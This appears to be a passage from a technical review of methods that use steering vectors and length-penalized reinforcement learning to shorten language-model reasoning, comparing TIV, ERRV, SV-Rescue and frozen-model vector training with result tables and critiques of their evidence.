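*TIV* (Thought Injection via Vectors; Cao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) learns its steering vectors from a length-penalized reward instead of computing them from long and short reasoning chains. It gives each layer its own vector and adds that vector to the newest token's state just after the attention heads.

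The idea comes from how attention works. When a model writes its answer, each attention head takes a weighted average over the earlier tokens. This average splits exactly into a part from the question and a part from the chain of thought:

attention output = [Z_q / (Z_q + Z_t)] × question part + [Z_t / (Z_q + Z_t)] × chain part

Z_q and Z_t are the total attention weights on the question and the chain before normalization. If Z_q is 1 and Z_t is 3, the chain's part gets three quarters of the weight in the output. Cao and colleagues reason that adding the chain's part directly as a vector could have the same effect as having the model write the chain.

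The algebra is correct for a single token in a single answer, but the chain of thought's contribution changes with the question, while TIV's vectors are the same for every input. A fixed vector can't hold the intermediate results of a particular problem. The trained models also still write over 6,000 tokens on average for AIME problems, so the vectors seem to change how the model reasons more than they replace the reasoning.

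TIV trains the model with GRPO in two stages. The first uses at most 50 questions and rewards only correctness. It also measures n̄, the average length of the correct responses. The second stage uses about 40,000 questions and trains the vectors and the weights together. Its reward uses the simple length penalty that Peng and colleagues analysed, with length divided by n̄, so a correct answer earns

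R = 1 − η × length / n̄

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Since n̄ is the same for every question, this version doesn't adjust to difficulty either.

Cao and colleagues report that TIV shortens output by more than 65% and keeps over 99% of the original accuracy, averaged across two R1-Distill models and three benchmarks. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 48.5% on AIME 2024 and from 91.2% to 88.6% on MATH-500, but small gains by the 1.5B model offset most of this loss in the average.

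| Version of R1-Distill 1.5B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.3%, 636 tokens | 82.0%, 4,972 | 29.0%, 16,240 |
| TIV | 75.9%, 236 tokens | 82.4%, 1,283 | 30.8%, 6,605 |
| TIV without the vectors | 74.3%, 334 tokens | 80.4%, 1,553 | 25.8%, 6,726 |
| TIV without the length penalty | 74.4%, 452 tokens | 81.6%, 2,811 | 30.8%, 9,021 |
| TIV without the first stage | 72.3%, 358 tokens | 79.0%, 1,898 | 24.2%, 7,655 |

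Training without the vectors achieved 76% of TIV's token reduction on GSM8K, 93% on MATH-500 and 99% on AIME. The vectors mainly helped accuracy, which was 1.6 to 5 points higher with them. Five points on AIME is 1.5 problems, and a second training run could change that difference. TIV is therefore mostly a length-penalized training method, with a vector that may reduce the harm to accuracy.

Cao and colleagues compared TIV with six other methods, including DPO, O1-Pruner and skipping the reasoning. None of the six is a steering vector, so the comparison doesn't show whether a learned vector is better than a computed one. It also leaves out the strongest length-training methods. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, on-policy SFT cut the 7B model's tokens by 71% on MATH-500 and 67% on AIME 2024, compared with 66% and 54% for TIV. It also lost less accuracy on both benchmarks.

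TIV's shortening did carry over to MMLU, where it cut the 7B model's responses by 56% with no loss of accuracy. The vectors slowed generation by 2% to 4% per token, which is negligible compared with these savings.

### Steering the responses a model learns from

A steering vector can also act only during training. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ERRV*, steered the rollouts in GRPO so that the model would learn from shorter and more accurate responses, then removed the vector. To compute this "reasoning vector", they sampled 16 responses to each question, took the shortest correct one and the longest incorrect one, and averaged the difference between their activations over a set of questions.

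This contrast mixes length with correctness. If the same question also has a long correct response, the difference for that question splits into two parts:

v = (short correct − long correct) + (long correct − long incorrect)

Han and colleagues wanted one vector to capture differences in both length and correctness, but they can't tell which difference shortens the reasoning without testing each separately. Some of the longest incorrect responses probably ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

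*VSPO* (2026), which also steers a model during training, describes a cleaner way to build a vector. A stronger model rewrites the same response in two opposite ways, so the versions differ mainly in the chosen property. For length, one version could be verbose and the other concise, with both correct.

#### Shorter responses without the vector

After adding the vector at strength α, Han and colleagues scale the state back to its original length:

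h′ = (h + αv) × |h| / |h + αv|

If h is (3, 4) and αv is (3, −4), for example, the sum is (6, 0) and the new state is (5, 0). The strength starts at α₀ and falls to zero along a cosine curve. At step s of S,

α = 0.5α₀ × [1 + cos(πs / S)]

The steering strength falls to half its starting value by the midpoint of training. Because the model changes as it learns, Han and colleagues recompute the vector about 18 times, using only ten questions each time. This adds about 90 minutes on one A100 GPU.

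Steered rollouts create a mismatch because they are generated with the vector, while the model being trained will later run without it. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each token by its probability without steering divided by its probability with steering. A token with a probability of 0.3 without the vector and 0.6 with it gets a weight of 0.5. The table gives accuracy and mean token count for models run without the vector, except in the second row.

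| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B | 77.9%, 955 tokens | 75.4%, 3,662 | 20.8%, 7,333 |
| 1.5B with the vector, no training | 76.4%, 698 tokens | 79.4%, 3,554 | 23.5%, 7,347 |
| 1.5B trained with ERRV | 79.0%, 720 tokens | 79.6%, 2,175 | 22.1%, 4,888 |
| 1.5B, ERRV with the correction | 82.1%, 824 tokens | 83.0%, 2,598 | 28.5%, 6,426 |
| Original 7B | 86.7%, 659 tokens | 88.4%, 3,171 | 39.8%, 6,862 |
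| 7B trained with ERRV | 87.3%, 558 tokens | 86.0%, 2,069 | 33.8%, 5,558 |
| 7B, ERRV with the correction | 88.5%, 730 tokens | 91.0%, 2,301 | 50.2%, 5,783 |

The vector alone shortened GSM8K responses by 27% but barely shortened those on the harder sets. Training with it shortened responses by an average of 33% in the 1.5B model and 23% in the 7B model. The 7B model lost 6 points on AIME and 2.6 on average. Han and colleagues allowed it an average loss of 3 points, compared with 2 for the 1.5B model. All the tests stopped responses at about 8,000 tokens, so shorter reasoning was also more likely to finish.

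The results table leaves out ordinary GRPO, so some of the accuracy gains could come from GRPO alone. The only comparison with ordinary GRPO is a plot of rollout lengths during training. ERRV's rollouts were shorter, and the gap grew even as the steering strength fell towards zero. This is good evidence that training had changed the model's weights to produce the shorter style.

It is less clear how the model absorbed that style, because the training objective contains no explicit length penalty. The 1.5B model's saving dropped to 18% with the correction, which should make the training goal nearly the same as ordinary GRPO's. Part of the uncorrected saving may therefore come from the model imitating steered responses more than their rewards justify. Without the correction, keeping the steering strength constant had a much larger effect, making responses 58% shorter and lowering accuracy by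 9 points. With the correction, constant and falling strength gave almost the same results.

There is little evidence that this training teaches the model which checks to keep. On MATH-500, tokens fell by 41%, but words and phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check" fell by 84%, from 16 per response to 2.5. GPT-4.1's classification of the sentences showed that verification, alternative approaches and filler together shrank more than the core steps. This suggests that the training cuts some kinds of sentence more than others, but not that it distinguishes useful checks from useless ones. Accuracy on competition problems also fell in the 8B model that Vitenko fine-tuned on responses steered with VERS.

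#### Whether the weights learn what the vector does

When a model is trained on steered responses, its weights can learn to rely on the steering vector if the vector is active while the training update is calculated, or to reproduce its effect if it is not. ERRV calculates the update for the unsteered model, so the weights have to learn to produce the steered behaviour without the vector.

In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) applied a steering vector during the weight updates of supervised fine-tuning and removed it for testing. The vector pointed from the model's own response towards the reference answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained this way on a reasoning model's answers scored 33.5% on MATH, compared with 18.1% after the same training without a vector. Adding the vector back at test time made a model trained this way worse. Chen and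 colleagues suggest that the vector supplies the style of the reference answers during training, so the weights learn what makes those answers correct.

If an operator wants shorter reasoning without a vector at run time, the update should leave the vector out, as ERRV does. ERRV's models still respond to the vector after training. Adding it to the trained 1.5B model raised the average saving from 33% to 39%, so the operator can still adjust length slightly.

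Jayabahu and Adeleke trained a model's weights to reproduce steered activations. At first, they trained only the component along the steering vector to match its steered value. The harder they pushed this component, the longer and worse the responses became, because the rest of the activation drifted and the later layers processed the result poorly. They solved this by training the model to match the entire target activation, with everything off the vector held at its original value.

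### Using a vector to rank wrong answers

GRPO gets no training signal from a question when every rollout is wrong. In a second set of experiments, Chen and colleagues introduced SV-Rescue, which uses a vector to rank those rollouts. They computed the vector by subtracting the average activation of wrong responses from that of correct ones, and scored each rollout by how far the activations of its later tokens point along it. For wrong rollouts only, SV-Rescue standardizes the scores within the group and adds a tenth of the result to the advantage.

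Suppose four wrong answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so their advantages change from zero to −0.11, −0.05, 0 and 0.16. Training then favours the fourth answer, although it is wrong, because its activations most resemble those of correct answers.

On competition mathematics, SV-Rescue raised the accuracy of three small models by 1.5 to 2.2 points compared with ordinary GRPO. On programming, it raised one model's score by 2.2 points, lowered another's by 2 and left the third's unchanged.

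These experiments target correctness and report no results on length, but the method could still affect it. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so a direction that separates right from wrong answers may also separate short from long ones. The ranking might then favour the shortest failed attempts, as AALC's length reward does. Anyone adapting SV-Rescue to save tokens would need to measure the length of wrong answers separately.

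### What a vector trained on a frozen model can recover

Unlike these methods, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) shows what vectors learn when the rest of the model is frozen. It uses reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer in each of two models, with a reward for correct answers and no length penalty. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

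| Model | Before training | Trained vectors | Full training | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 42.9% | 43.8% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.7% | 25.8% | 26.4% | 96% |

For Qwen, the vectors achieved about 97% of the gain from full training, or (42.9 − 14.3) / (43.8 − 14.3). They contain about 100,000 numbers, while full training can change all 7 billion weights. A single vector in one of Qwen's middle layers reached about 40%.

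Part of the gain comes from making the output less random. Before any training, Qwen scores 24.8% and Llama 21.5% if they always pick the most likely next token instead of sampling. On Llama, this change accounts for about two thirds of the apparent gain from full training.

Some of the remaining accuracy gain comes from the first word of the response. The vector trained at Qwen's last layer mostly made the model begin with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without a vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the same opening made R1-Distill 7B's responses much shorter and less accurate. A direction that improves one model's answers could therefore shorten another's reasoning too much, so its effect on length needs testing in each model.

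Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, studied R1-Distill and Qwen3 models, which are closer to those in the length experiments. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, then froze the original model and trained one vector per layer to make it imitate the teacher. On most of their tasks, which included science and programming as well as mathematics, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the teacher's gain. The vectors worked less well when the teacher differed more from the original model, and when they were placed near the last layer.

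Cai and colleagues also found that many different vectors can have similar effects. With their first set of vectors, R1-Distill 1.5B scored 67.5% on a science benchmark. It still scored 62.0% with the eighth set, which was constrained during training to be at right angles to the previous seven. This is another reason to doubt that a successful vector is the direction the model itself uses.

Cai and colleagues' vectors lay almost entirely outside the directions in which activations vary most. The top 10% of principal components held only 1% to 2% of each vector's squared length, compared with 10% for a random direction. Manifold Steering, by contrast, keeps only the part of its vector that lies within a few top components. Cai and colleagues' vectors target correctness, so this finding doesn't contradict Manifold Steering's results on length, but it shows that such a projection can discard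 the important part of a useful direction.

Both studies show that a fixed shift at each layer can reproduce much of the effect of training for correctness, so a shift could plausibly reproduce much of a length penalty's effect too. They don't establish that it would, or that the steered model would match a trained one on hard problems. A direct test would freeze the weights of R1-Distill 7B, train only the vectors with a length-penalized reward, and compare the result with full training on the same reward. TIV comes close to this test, but it also changes the model's weights.

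### Cost, removal and selectivity

Like an ordinary steering vector, a vector trained on a frozen model takes little storage, and switching it off restores the original model exactly. TIV also changes the model's weights, so switching off its vectors doesn't restore the original model, and Cao and colleagues don't report how the model behaves with the vectors off. ERRV needs nothing extra at run time, but an operator who wants the original behaviour has to keep a copy of the original model.

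Training a vector by reinforcement learning still takes considerable compute because the model has to generate rollouts. Sinii and colleagues used 2,048 per step. If each had 1,000 tokens, 500 steps would produce about a billion tokens, which would take 205 GPU-hours at the rate of 5 million tokens per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Freezing the weights saves memory during training but doesn't reduce this generation time. Imitating a teacher, as Cai and colleagues did, first requires training the teacher.

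Selectivity is harder to get from a vector that is the same at every token. Cai and colleagues therefore tested a version whose strength depends on the token's state:

h′ = h + σ(a · h)b

Here b is the direction, and σ(a · h) is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the shift each token gets. Near the end of the network, where fixed vectors had done badly, the gate improved results at all four layers tested. A fixed strength with the same number of parameters did not, so the benefit came from varying the strength. The gate values in these layers clustered near 0 and 1, so the model had learned to switch the vector on at some tokens and off at others.

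Vitenko wanted the VERS gate to behave this way, but it failed to raise accuracy. A gate trained on the reward could learn from the final answer which tokens to leave alone, without separate labels for useful checks. But Cai and colleagues' gate learned to imitate a more accurate teacher, so its success doesn't show that it could tell useful checks from redundant ones.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead uses GRPO to train a separate 4-billion-parameter controller that makes the steering decisions, while R1-Distill 7B stays frozen. The operator can remove the controller at any time, but using it means running a second model more than half the size of the first. The method therefore reduces total compute only if shortening the reasoning saves more than the controller uses.
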